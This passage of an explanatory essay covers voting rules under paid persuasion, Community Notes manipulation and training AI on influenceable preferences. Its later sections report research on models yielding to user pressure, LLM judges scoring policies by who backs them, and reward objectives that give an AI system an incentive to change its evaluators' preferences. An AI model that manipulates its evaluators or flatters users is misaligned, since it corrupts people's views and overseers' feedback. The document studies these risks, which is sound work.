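A critic can reasonably say that the council has replaced one influence with another. The leader moved support from 42% to 55%, and the weekend's organisers produced 52%. The organisers chose the briefing materials, invited the experts and trained the moderators. If they had used an AI mediator, its developer's choices would have shaped the discussion too. The order of topics could also matter if participants hear about the cost when they are fresh and about the timetable when they are tired.

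A false claim is more likely to be challenged in deliberation than in a leader's speech, because participants hear from opponents and can question the experts, and everybody can read the briefing materials afterwards. But this depends on whom the organisers invite. If both experts accept the same wrong estimate of passenger numbers, questioning them is unlikely to expose it.

The council can reduce this risk by letting each side veto briefing materials and invite half of the experts. Supporters and opponents of the levy may find it easier to agree on a fair procedure than on the levy. But people outside both camps would still have no say. The bus company and the motoring group may both fail to mention that the depot refuses to promote women, and Ewa has no seat on the committee.

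The town can also measure how much the organisers influence the result by randomly assigning half the discussion groups to a briefing by the levy's supporters and half to one by its opponents. If support ended at 54% with one briefing and 50% with the other, the choice of briefing would account for about 4 points. If it ended at 65% and 39%, the participants would mostly be repeating what they had read, and the council should give their answers little weight.

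This test needs many participants. With 100 people on each side, the difference between the two figures has a margin of error of about ±14 points, so the council could detect only a very large effect. With 1,000 on each side, the margin is about ±4 points. Few towns could pay for a weekend on that scale, but an AI mediator might make a shorter online version affordable. The town could then vary the mediator in the same way, using systems from different developers. It would have to check that those systems influenced people differently, because DeliberationBench found that six models from six companies shifted people's views in much the same way.

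## Choosing an aggregation rule when someone can pay to change opinions

Whichever version of residents' preferences the council counts, it needs an aggregation rule to combine them. Most research on manipulating such rules concerns voters who misreport what they want. A rule that prevents misreporting may do nothing to stop someone from paying to change what voters want.

### Misreporting and persuasion

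A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, reviews two results on when such rules exist. The first is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem: if three or more options can win and people may rank them in any way, only a dictatorship is strategyproof. The second is an exception for single-peaked preferences, where the options lie along a line and each person has a favourite point on it and likes options less the further they are from that point. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that rules which choose the median are strategyproof for such preferences.

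Suppose five residents tell the council how many pounds a year the bus levy should be. Anna says 10, Bilal 30, Carla 50, David 70 and Ewa 90. The mean and the median are both 50. If the council uses the mean, David can pretend to want 100, which raises the levy to 56, closer to the 70 he wants. If the council uses the median, the same lie doesn't change the levy, because Carla's answer is still in the middle.

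Suppose a bus company wants a higher levy and will pay for a campaign. If it persuades Ewa to want 100, the mean rises from 50 to 52 and the median stays at 50. If it persuades Carla to want 65, the median rises to 65 and the mean only to 53. The median rule is still strategyproof, and Carla reports her new preference honestly, but the company has gained 15 pounds per resident.

The company will therefore try to persuade different people under the two rules. Under the mean, a change of one pound has the same effect whoever makes it, so the company will look for the people who are easiest to move, including those who already agree with it. Under the median, making supporters more enthusiastic wastes money, and the company needs to get people to cross the middle.

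The median gives residents no reason to lie about the levy they want, but it can be much cheaper than the mean to shift by persuasion. If 101 residents want levies of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100 pounds, the company can raise the median from 50 to 65 by persuading the 15 people who want between 50 and 64 to want 65. This changes their preferred levies by a total of 120 pounds, whereas raising the mean by the same amount would require a total change of 1,515 pounds.

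Majority rule in a yes-or-no vote is also strategyproof, since voting against what one wants can only help the other side. A persuader again needs to change only enough people's opinions to form a majority.

### Kunievsky's model of an elite that can buy a majority

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, worked out what a ruling elite would do if it could pay to change public opinion but still needed a majority for its policies. There are two possible policies, 0 and 1, and each period goes as follows:

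1. Chance determines which policy the elite wants. It wants policy 1 with probability π.
2. The elite observes the share of the public, *p*, that supports policy 1.
3. It can pay a persuasion cost, *c*, to change that share.
4. The policy with majority support takes effect. If the public is evenly split, the elite chooses.
5. The elite receives a benefit *H* if it gets the policy it wants, and nothing otherwise.

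The next period begins with public opinion wherever the elite left it. The cost of moving opinion depends only on how far it moves, is the same in both directions, and is convex, meaning each further point costs more than the one before.

In the last period, the elite has no future to prepare for, so it spends nothing if the majority already supports the policy the elite wants. Otherwise, the cheapest way to get its policy is to bring support to exactly one half, and it does so if this costs less than the benefit, *H*. Let Δ be the distance from one half at which *c*(Δ) = *H*. The elite acts if support is less than Δ away from one half and spends nothing if it is further away.

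Suppose *H* = 1 and moving opinion by a share *x* of the public costs 25*x*². Then Δ is 0.2, so the elite will act if at least 30% of the public supports its policy. If persuasion becomes cheaper and costs only 4*x*², the elite can afford to start from much lower support:

| Support for the elite's policy | Cost of reaching half at 25*x*² | Cost of reaching half at 4*x*² |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.06 | 0.01 |
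| 35% | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| 25% | 1.56 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 4.00 | 0.64 |

At the higher cost, the elite raises support to 50% if it starts at 35%, but not if it starts at 25%. At the lower cost, it does so in both cases. Even raising support from zero to 50% would cost only 1, exactly what the policy is worth to the elite.

#### The pull towards an even split

An elite that expects to rule for longer also has to consider what it may want later. Suppose there is one more period after this one, the elite is equally likely to want either policy then, and it cares about both periods equally. Persuasion costs 25*x*². At present, 65% of the public supports policy 1, which the elite also wants.

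If the elite does nothing now and wants policy 0 next time, it will have to pay 0.56 to bring support for policy 1 down to one half. It will want policy 0 half the time, so the expected cost is 0.28. If it instead pays 0.06 now to lower support from 65% to 60%, the later move would cost 0.25, or 0.125 on average, and the total expected cost falls to about 0.19. The elite therefore pays to weaken support for a policy it currently favours, because a smaller majority will be cheaper to overturn.

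Kunievsky calls this the "polarization pull". He proves that a single elite never moves opinion further from an even split, whether it plans for two periods or an unlimited number, and that once the public is evenly split, the elite keeps it there.

Kunievsky also concludes that cheaper persuasion speeds up this movement. His proof compares single steps while holding the value of future positions fixed, but cheaper persuasion also makes later moves cheaper, so the elite has less to gain from preparing for them. In the example, if 65% of the public supports policy 1, the elite's best move is to lower support to 60%, whether persuasion costs 25*x*² or 4*x*². If 80% supports it, the elite does nothing at the higher cost but lowers support to 70% at the lower cost. Kunievsky's numerical solutions also show elites intervening from a wider range of starting points as persuasion gets cheaper.

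#### Two rival elites

An evenly split public is less attractive to an elite that is about to hand over power. Kunievsky considers two elites, A and B, that take turns in power and always want opposite policies. Suppose again that 65% of the public supports policy 1 and persuasion costs 25*x*². A wants policy 1 now, and B will rule next.

If A does nothing, B will get its way in the next period, either because it wants policy 1 or because it pays 0.56 to overturn the majority. But if A pays 0.06 to raise support to 70%, overturning the majority would cost B 1, as much as B would gain from it, and in the model B then leaves the majority alone. A benefits if it still wants policy 1, which happens half the time, so it gains 0.5 on average for a payment of 0.06. From the same starting point, an elite without a rival would lower support to 60%.

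Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock" because it protects only one of the two policies that A might want. A semi-lock is harder to reach when persuasion is cheaper. If persuasion costs 4*x*², only unanimous support is safe from B, and raising support from 65% to 100% would cost A 0.49 for an expected gain of 0.5. If persuasion is any cheaper, B can afford to overturn any majority. In Kunievsky's simulations of long rivalries, high costs can preserve large majorities, while low costs lead to an even split.

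#### What the model leaves out

Kunievsky derived his results from assumptions and used no data on governments or parties, so the results are not evidence of what elites do. He also leaves the elite's motives open, so the elite could be trying to win support for policies that are good for everyone.

One doubtful assumption is that opinion stays where the elite leaves it. In the long-term follow-up of AI persuasion described earlier, most of the effect had faded within months. If opinion drifts back this quickly, an elite that pays now to make later changes easier is mostly wasting its money. The incentive to keep the public divided also depends on the elite not knowing what it will want later, so a party with fixed aims has much less reason to do it.

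The fall in cost from 25*x*² to 4*x*² is larger than current estimates for AI support. The estimate mentioned earlier suggests AI cuts the cost per persuaded voter by about half at most. If the cost fell by half, to 12.5*x*², the elite would act in the last period if at least 22% of the public supported its policy, compared with 30% at 25*x*².

"Polarization" in the model also means only that the public is close to evenly split, not that the two sides are far apart or dislike each other. The residents of a town could be evenly split over a bus levy and still get along well.

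The last-period result relies on fewer of these assumptions. If votes beyond the threshold cost a persuader money and have no value to him, he will stop soon after reaching it, although a real campaigner would aim for some margin of safety. A council that suspects paid influence therefore has more reason to examine a 51% result than a 70% one.

### Requiring more than a simple majority

If persuaders aim for the threshold, the council could raise it. Suppose the levy has 35% support and raising support by *x* costs 25*x*². Reaching two-thirds would cost about 2.5, compared with 0.56 for one half, so an elite that values the levy at 1 would pay to reach one half but not two-thirds. If raising support cost only 4*x*², reaching two-thirds would cost about 0.4, and the higher threshold would no longer deter that elite.

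A supermajority rule also makes measures easier to block. If one-third of the town can block the levy, the car park owner doesn't have to win a majority against it. Another rule requires a majority within each of two opposed groups, such as the 60% of residents who drive and the 40% who don't. This stops a persuader from getting a measure passed by winning over one group alone, but gives each group a veto.

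To compare the rules, suppose a persuader wants to pass a measure supported by 40% of drivers and 15% of non-drivers, or 30% of the town. Elsewhere, another persuader wants to block a measure supported by 60% of drivers and 85% of non-drivers, or 70% of the town. Ignoring the odd vote needed to break a tie, they would have to change the minds of the following shares of all residents:

| Rule | To pass the measure with 30% support | To block the measure with 70% support |
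|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 20% | 20% |
| Two-thirds majority | 37% | 3% |
| Majority in both groups | 20%, of whom 14 points must be non-drivers | 6%, all drivers |

Only the simple majority treats the two persuaders alike. According to May's theorem, which List also reviews, majority rule is the only rule for two options that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters equally, treats both options equally and responds positively to changes in votes. A two-thirds rule doesn't treat the options equally, because it protects whatever is already in place, even if earlier persuasion put it there. The town's wide roads would become harder to change, although building them didn't require two-thirds support.

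Supermajorities can still help when a persuader controls what voters learn. In *Persuading Voters*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) analyse a politician who designs a public test of a policy. They show that under simple majority rule the politician can use different test results to win over different majorities, and may leave a majority of voters worse off.

This can happen even if nobody lies. Suppose a new bus depot would cost the district that hosts it 3 and benefit each of the town's other two districts by 1. If each district is equally likely to be the host, each expects to lose one-third, so all three vote no. The mayor then commissions an honest study to identify the best site. Whichever district it names, the other two vote yes and the depot passes by two to one. Before the study, every district could expect to be better off if the study were never done. A rule requiring unanimity would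 have stopped the depot.

Alonso and Câmara give conditions under which a majority of voters would prefer a supermajority or unanimity rule, because the politician would have to provide more informative evidence to win. Their argument is about information that a politician chooses to produce, so it applies less well to a rival who spreads unsolicited claims.

### Community Notes

The best-documented use of cross-group agreement is Community Notes on X. Users write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. A note needs support from people who usually disagree, so a large number of favourable ratings is not enough on its own. Meta, TikTok and Google have adopted similar systems.

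The core of the method predicts each rating with a formula:

*r* = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, *f*ᵤ is the rater's outlook, and *f*ₙ is the outlook the note reflects. *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after the algorithm accounts for the other terms, and X normally publishes a note only if *i*ₙ is above 0.40. The algorithm estimates all these values from past ratings, without using anyone's stated politics.

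Suppose μ and *i*ᵤ sum to 0.3 for every rater, and the two sides have outlooks of +0.5 and −0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the +0.5 side rates a note 0.9 on average and the −0.5 side rates it 0.1. The values that fit are *i*ₙ = 0.2 and *f*ₙ = 0.8, so X doesn't publish the note. If both sides rate a second note 0.75, then *i*ₙ = 0.45 and *f*ₙ = 0, and X publishes it.

This result wouldn't change if the first side made up nine-tenths of the raters. The first note would then have the higher average rating, 0.82 compared with 0.75, but its helpfulness score would still be 0.2. (This example ignores the real algorithm's penalty on large values.) A campaign that wins over only one side therefore gains very little. *Aggregation* likewise contrasts the algorithm with majority voting, which would favour notes that appeal to the largest ideological group.

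#### How often the two sides agree

The main drawback of this method is that most notes never appear. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that 8.3% of notes submitted to X between January 2021 and January 2025 reached "helpful" status, after an average delay of 26 hours. By then most people who were going to see the post had seen it. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that raters reached a consensus on 11.5% of notes, including those they agreed were unhelpful.

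Some notes go unpublished because they are poor or never receive the five ratings needed for a decision, so a low publication rate doesn't by itself show that the rule is too strict. But Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts that had accurate notes never displayed them. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), researchers have also found that accurate notes are less likely to reach "helpful" status when the subject is more polarising, such as a national election.

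Blocking is easier than passing here too. Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on artificial notes and raters. It became useless when about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes that deserved publication, even without coordinating. The algorithm mostly detected and removed such raters when they were below that level, but above it they shifted the consensus so far that they no longer looked unusual. X's live system has further defences, so the 12% figure may not apply to it.

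*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found similar evidence in real ratings of notes that X had displayed and later withdrawn. When the researchers reran the selection without potentially polarised ratings, the results suggested that raters with an opposing outlook had reduced the consensus on notes that would otherwise have seemed more helpful. But some of those raters may have spotted real faults, and an algorithm can't tell a sincere objection from a partisan one by the rating alone.

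People can also fake agreement across groups. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and members of X's team, showed that coordinated accounts could make a note appear to have support from opposing sides. The team has since added protections to X's system. Any rule that distinguishes groups by their behaviour gives someone a reason to imitate that behaviour.

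Agreement between groups does not protect against an influence that reaches both. If drivers and non-drivers ask similar chatbots about the levy and get the same mistaken estimate of its cost, they may agree because of that mistake.

### Discounting opinions that share a source

The council could instead give less weight to people who rely on the same source. This is statistically sound if the council wants to use opinions as evidence. If every pair of opinions has a correlation of ρ, then *n* opinions are as informative about the average as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, 1,000 opinions are worth about 91 independent ones, and 100,000 are worth about 100.

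Suppose 60 residents support the road charge and 40 oppose it, and 40 of the supporters follow the same newsletter. One possible rule gives each group of followers a total weight equal to the square root of its size. The 40 readers then count as about 6.3 people, so the charge loses by 40 to 26.3.

The newsletter's owner can easily get around this rule. If he publishes the same text under four names, each with ten readers, the readers' combined weight doubles to 12.6. With 40 names, it is back to 40. The council would have to find out who owns each newsletter and who wrote the text, and a rich persuader can afford to make that difficult.

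The rule also conflicts with one person, one vote. In May's theorem, treating voters equally means the result can't depend on who cast which vote. Under the square-root rule, a reader of the newsletter has about a sixth of the influence of her neighbour, although both are residents and would pay the same charge. The council also couldn't keep the ballot secret, because it would have to know what each voter reads and how she voted.

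People often get information from the same source because they share an interest. The drivers at Ewa's bus depot may all read their union's newsletter because it reports on their pay. Discounting their votes for this would weaken a group that needs to organise to be heard, while the votes of a few unconnected wealthy residents would keep their full weight.

So discounting is appropriate for advice but not for binding votes. The council can discount answers when it surveys residents about whether buses run late, because nobody has a right to influence an estimate. Community Notes similarly sets aside support that a shared outlook can explain. A user whose rating has little effect loses no political right, but Carla would lose one if the council reduced the weight of her ballot.

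### Controlling the agenda

Someone who controls which options people vote on, and in what order, may not have to persuade anyone. The political scientist William Riker made this a central argument of *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). He started from majority cycles, another of Condorcet's discoveries. Suppose the town is divided into three equal groups:

- The first prefers the road charge to the bus levy, and the levy to neither.
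- The second prefers the levy to neither, and neither to the charge.
- The third prefers neither to the charge, and the charge to the levy.

Two-thirds of residents prefer the charge to the levy, two-thirds prefer the levy to neither, and two-thirds prefer neither to the charge. If the chair of the council wants the charge, she can first hold a vote between the levy and neither. The levy wins, then loses to the charge. If she wants neither, she can start with a vote between the charge and the levy. The charge wins, then loses to neither. She can get any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes.

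Riker concluded that voting results are arbitrary and can't reveal a will of the people. He also described what *Can populism be defended* calls "heresthetic politicians", who break up a winning coalition by bringing a new issue to the front of political debate. A councillor who is losing the argument over traffic might start one over who gets the camera contract. Residents who agreed about traffic may then end up on opposite sides, although none of them has changed their mind about it.

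Mackie (2009) replies in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* that Riker greatly exaggerated the problem. Studies of real voters' preferences find that cycles are absent or trivial, and common voting rules usually give the same result when applied to those preferences. List adds that, mathematically, cycles are likely in a large electorate only if people's rankings are spread almost perfectly evenly, and small departures from that pattern usually make them very unlikely.

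This evidence mostly concerns preferences that nobody had manipulated to produce a cycle. A persuader with a good survey might be able to create a cycle if opinion is already almost evenly divided. But he would need to know a lot about how people rank every option, and it would often be simpler to persuade them to support the option he wants.

Mackie suggests equal access to the agenda as a remedy. The council could let any 200 residents add an option to the ballot, and compare every pair of options instead of eliminating them one at a time. This takes power away from the chair, but it lets a persuader add options that confuse voters or split his opponents. Voters also have to pay more attention to a long ballot, so they may rely more on their party's advice.

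Timing is easier to control. Because persuasion fades, whoever chooses the date of a vote can take advantage of a campaign by holding the vote just after it. The council can fix the date well in advance, or require the levy to pass twice, six months apart. A persuader would then have to pay for much of the campaign again, while residents who have good reasons for their views would probably vote the same way both times. The drawback is a delay, which could be serious if the town needs the buses now.

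### Whether deliberation makes aggregation easier

John Dryzek and Christian List argued in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003) that discussion before a vote can create the conditions in which aggregation works well. They didn't expect everyone to agree. According to List's later review, people may instead reach a "meta-consensus", an agreement about what they disagree about. This could happen in three steps:

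1. Discussion leads people to see the decision in terms of a common issue, such as cost against quality of service.
2. They agree on where each option lies between the two ends.
3. Each person works out which point they like best, and prefers other options less the further away they are.

Their preferences are then single-peaked. Majority voting can no longer produce a cycle, so the chair gains nothing from choosing the order of votes, and nobody has a reason to lie under the median rule. A resident who wants either an excellent bus service or none at all would not fit this pattern, because she likes the cheap, basic service in the middle least. Her preferences would become single-peaked if discussion convinced her that a basic service is better than none.

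List, Luskin and colleagues tested this in *Deliberation, single-peakedness, and the possibility of meaningful democracy*, using nine deliberative polls on 13 issues, from energy in Texas to the Australian monarchy. After deliberation, a larger share of participants tended to have preferences that were single-peaked along the same line. The increase was greater among participants who ended up better informed, and smaller on more prominent issues such as the monarchy, where people probably had firmer opinions to begin with. So deliberation may help least in the disputes that attract the most paid persuasion.

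A common objection, which List traces to the economist Jonathan Aldred and others, is that many issues can't be reduced to a single line. With the bus levy, for example, residents may care about cost, pollution and who gets the contract. List replies that weaker kinds of agreement also prevent cycles, such as when any three options include one that nobody ranks last. But the median rule still requires the options to be arranged on a line.

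List also proved a limit on what deliberation can achieve. He treated deliberation as a procedure that turns people's initial rankings into new ones, and set out five conditions for it. One is that people's final views on two options depend only on everyone's initial views on those two, which prevents participants from gaining by misstating their opinions. With more than two options, the only procedure that meets all five conditions changes nobody's mind. So if deliberation does change minds, participants may have a reason to exaggerate or hide their views during the discussion, even if the vote that follows is strategyproof.

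A shared way of seeing the issue doesn't have to come from good arguments, either. List and colleagues acknowledge that participants might just copy opinion leaders whose own preferences are single-peaked. Whoever gets the town to judge the levy by its cost rather than by pollution may also change who is in the middle. The bus company could then direct its campaign at Carla and the people who think like her.

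## Training an AI system on preferences it can change

When a chatbot learns from people's ratings, its answers can change the people who rate them. Suppose the council hires a developer to build a chatbot that answers residents' questions about transport, and the developer trains it on residents' ratings. The developer has to decide what the training should reward. The ratings also have to be firm enough to learn from, and there is evidence that many are not.

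### Whether people notice a changed choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators would notice if the software reversed their choice between two answers. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and justified each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

Annotators objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people flagged none of theirs. One had chosen an answer explaining that people linked Lucifer with the morning star because of Venus. When the page showed the rival answer instead, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the annotator praised it as specific and accurate. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness", and earlier experiments found it at a similar rate when people chose between photographs of faces. Nine of Wu's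 annotators who had flagged nothing described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people had noticed it without objecting.

The result suggests that many choices between chatbot answers are weakly held, and that a fluent justification is poor evidence that an annotator meant the choice. It doesn't mean that 91% of ratings are wrong, because ordinary annotation software records what people click without swapping it. The annotators also couldn't see the other answer on the second page, and many may have thought the two were about equally good. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

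Weak choices can damage a reward model in ways a developer can easily miss. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer with a two-point lead wins 88% of comparisons. If 10% of the labels are reversed at random, it wins about 80%, and the model fits a lead of 1.4 points. If 30% are reversed, the fitted lead falls to 0.6. The better answer still scores higher, so the model's score barely changes on a test that only counts how often it picks the right answer.

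Wu found this pattern when training reward models on deliberately corrupted labels. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average lead fell by half with about 16% of labels reversed for a small model and about 33% for a larger one. With half the labels reversed, using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers worked no better than picking at random, yet the scores of its picks kept rising as the number of answers grew. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than reversing those on the clearest 30%. Annotators are probably least certain about close pairs, but nobody has shown how many labels in commercial training are this unstable.

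### Judgements that change from one day to the next

Annotators can also change their answers without anybody tricking them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session contained 60 comparisons, including the same six shown twice. The 404 people who completed at least three valid sessions over up to two weeks changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time on average. They were less consistent when a comparison involved more trade-offs.

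When people answer the same question inconsistently, no model can predict their answers perfectly. If Anna gives her usual answer to a question 80% of the time, even a perfect model of her will mispredict one answer in five. Keswani and colleagues found that models' error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. For the least stable group, errors also tended to increase with time since training.

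A developer can't simply discard the changes as noise. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case the developer should prefer their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case the later answers are better. Their choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well. But Wu's annotators gave plausible reasons for choices they hadn't made, so a developer who collects reasons should also check whether they predict what the person chooses next time.

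Unstable answers can also make a chatbot seem more influential than it is. If 15% of residents would answer a question differently next week anyway, a developer who compares their answers before and after they use the chatbot will see many changes that the chatbot didn't cause.

### Language models as judges

Some developers replace human annotators with language models, which don't get tired. But models also respond to who supports a proposal. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to score two policies, a shared customs platform and a system for reporting cyber incidents, from 0 to 100. He changed only which government or bloc supported each policy, and ran the test both with and without asking for a short justification.

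The figures below show how many points lower the models scored the policies when China or Russia supported them than when the United States did:

| Model | China, score only | China, with a reason | Russia, score only | Russia, with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 17.3 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 17.5 | 18.1 | 15.1 | 22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.1 | 15.8 | 48.8 | 32.8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.4 | 13.3 | 4.2 | 27.0 |

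These effects resemble those of the party labels Cohen showed his students. A supporter's identity can be relevant, since a government might back a shared platform to get its data. But nobody had asked the models to consider who supported a policy, and a developer who saw only the scores wouldn't know that they had. Asking a model to explain its score also changed the score. DeepSeek appeared almost even-handed until it was asked for reasons. The test used two policies and ten runs for each combination of policy and supporter, so the exact figures may not carry over to other prompts.

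The user's own words can have a similar effect. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested ten models on ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They asked the same question in each side's vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the wording reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of question pairs for models whose weights anyone can download, and 4.2% for closed models. Models also moved towards the user's side when told whether the user was liberal or conservative.

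So if Bilal asks about the road charge in his party's terms, he may get an answer that favors his party's position and rate it highly. The developer would then have a high rating for an answer that mostly repeated Bilal's own view.

Models also give up their choices under pressure. When Wu told fifteen models that they had chosen an answer they had rejected, nine of them almost never accepted the claim. But when a user pressed the models to abandon their choice, the typical model did so in about 91% of trials.

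### When each model learns from its own audience

Even stable ratings can mislead a developer if they come from an unusual group of users. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose between AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. If each company trains its model on its own users' ratings, the models could become more different and attract even more one-sided audiences.

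A simplified version of their model shows when this happens. Half the users are at −1 on a political scale and half are at 1, while one AI model is at −0.1 and another is at 0.1. If each AI model is a distance *d* from the centre, a user picks the closer one with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2*αd*)), where *α* is how strongly users respond to politics. With *α* at 2, about 60% of right-wing users choose the right-hand model, so its audience has an average position of 0.2. If the developer trains each model to match its audience's average after every round, 69% of right-wing users choose the right-hand model in the second round and 82% in the third. If the developer instead lets each model move only 40% of the way from the centre to its audience's average, the models drift back together.

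Törnberg and colleagues trained copies of the same model on simulated ratings from audiences that were 90% Democratic or 90% Republican. They then asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. Across three model families, the copies chose different answers on 12% to 41% of the questions, and the differences leaned in the expected political direction in every run.

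Mixing the two audiences' ratings greatly reduced the effect. In a test with one small model, the copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own audience's ratings. They disagreed on 16.9% when half of each copy's ratings came from the general public, and on 3.8% when all of them did.

These figures don't measure what is happening in the market. The 90/10 split was deliberately extreme, and every simulated Democrat or Republican ranked the answers by what their party as a group preferred. With gentler training, two of the model families diverged on less than 4% of the questions. Some of the disagreement could also be random, and the researchers didn't check this by training two copies of a model on the same audience. No one has shown that users would notice such differences and switch models because of them.

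### What survives repeated selection

A model can also narrow over time if each version learns from what the previous one wrote. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, analyse a cycle with two participants, the model's owner and the public:

1. The owner selects from the model's outputs, favouring those it scores highly.
2. The owner trains the next version on that selection.
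3. The public upvotes and shares what it likes from the new version.
4. Those outputs join the data for the next round.

Small preferences compound quickly in such a cycle. If the owner scores one answer one point above another and selects from a large pool, each round multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scored answer by about 2.7. A model that starts by giving each answer half the time gives the higher-scored one 73% of the time after one round and 95% after three.

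Suppose the council's chatbot can give brief, detailed or cautious answers. If the owner likes brief and detailed answers equally and the public likes detailed and cautious ones equally, only detailed answers remain. If the public instead likes cautious answers best and detailed ones second, the result is still detailed answers, because the owner's selection has already removed the cautious ones and the public can choose only from what is left.

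Falahati and colleagues prove that when the owner's favourite outputs differ from the public's, this cycle can't do all of the following:

- keep some outputs that only the owner likes best and some that only the public likes best
- give the owner and the public equal influence
- reach the same result whatever the first version was like

They conclude that designers must choose which property to give up. But their other results imply that when the favourites differ, the cycle always loses the variety described in the first condition, even if designers accept unequal influence. A developer who wants variety has to change the cycle itself, for example by continuing to add text that people wrote themselves, since the proofs assume that the model's own outputs eventually swamp the original data.

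The proofs also assume that the public's tastes never change. But people who see only detailed answers for a year may come to prefer them, and their votes will then seem to confirm the owner's selection.

### A system that can change its own score

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an AI system that can change the preferences of the person evaluating it. Reinforcement learning usually scores each step with a fixed function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), where *s* is the current state of the world, *a* is the system's action and *s*′ is the state that follows. The paper replaces *R* with a family of functions *R*_θ, where θ stands for everything that affects the person's evaluation, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can change θ as well as the world, so it can change the function that will score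 its next action.

Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. A system can either show him some, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing. By his original preferences, each step of conspiracy content is worth −100. Once he becomes a believer, he values each further step at +100. Doing nothing is worth 0.

| Action and who scores it | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
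|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Show the content, scored by Bob as he is at each step | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Show the content, scored by his original preferences | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Show the content, scored by his later preferences | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

If the developer adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, influencing him yields a total 100 higher than doing nothing over three steps. The objective therefore contains an influence incentive, meaning that changing what Bob wants is part of the best way to score well. This is true even if nobody instructs the system to change Bob and it has no view about conspiracies. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have this kind of objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

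The developer can't tell from the scores alone whether the influence is bad. The scores could be exactly the same if Bob hated his first physiotherapy session and was later glad that somebody kept him going, and most people would want the system to influence him in that case. The developer therefore has to judge the influence itself, using tests like those for covert influence or deprivation.

### Keeping to the preferences people started with

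One remedy is to score everything by the person's original preferences, so that the system gains nothing from changing them. This protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he is already a believer when the developer collects his ratings, the system scores highest by continuing to show him the content. If he later loses interest by chance, it scores better by drawing him back in than by respecting his new wishes. This problem is called lock-in, and retraining may not end it, because Bob will ask for the same content again if he is still a believer.

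A therapy chatbot could do the same to a patient who starts out endorsing unhealthy habits of thought. The developer has measured his preferences accurately, but he came to therapy to change them.

Using original preferences doesn't remove every reason to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life. An AI assistant that went by his original preferences should push him into poetry and keep him there. He would be unhappy at every step, and the objective would give his unhappiness no weight.

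### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, two of which they devised themselves. They differ mainly in whose evaluation counts:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Influence it rewards | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Any change that raises later scores by more than it costs | Turns Bob into a believer |
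| Final reward | The person at the end, judging every step | Any change that leaves them pleased with what happened | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Changes that serve their first wishes | Locks those wishes in, even if the person becomes miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Changes that this imagined person would approve of | Can't help people improve on what would have happened anyway, and can still push the poet into poetry |
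| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | None | May allow almost nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next step | Changes that pay off at once | Rewards clickbait and can't plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody has declared correct | Changes that serve those preferences | Someone has to choose them |
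| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | Only changes that none of them rates as worse than inaction | Often allows only inaction |

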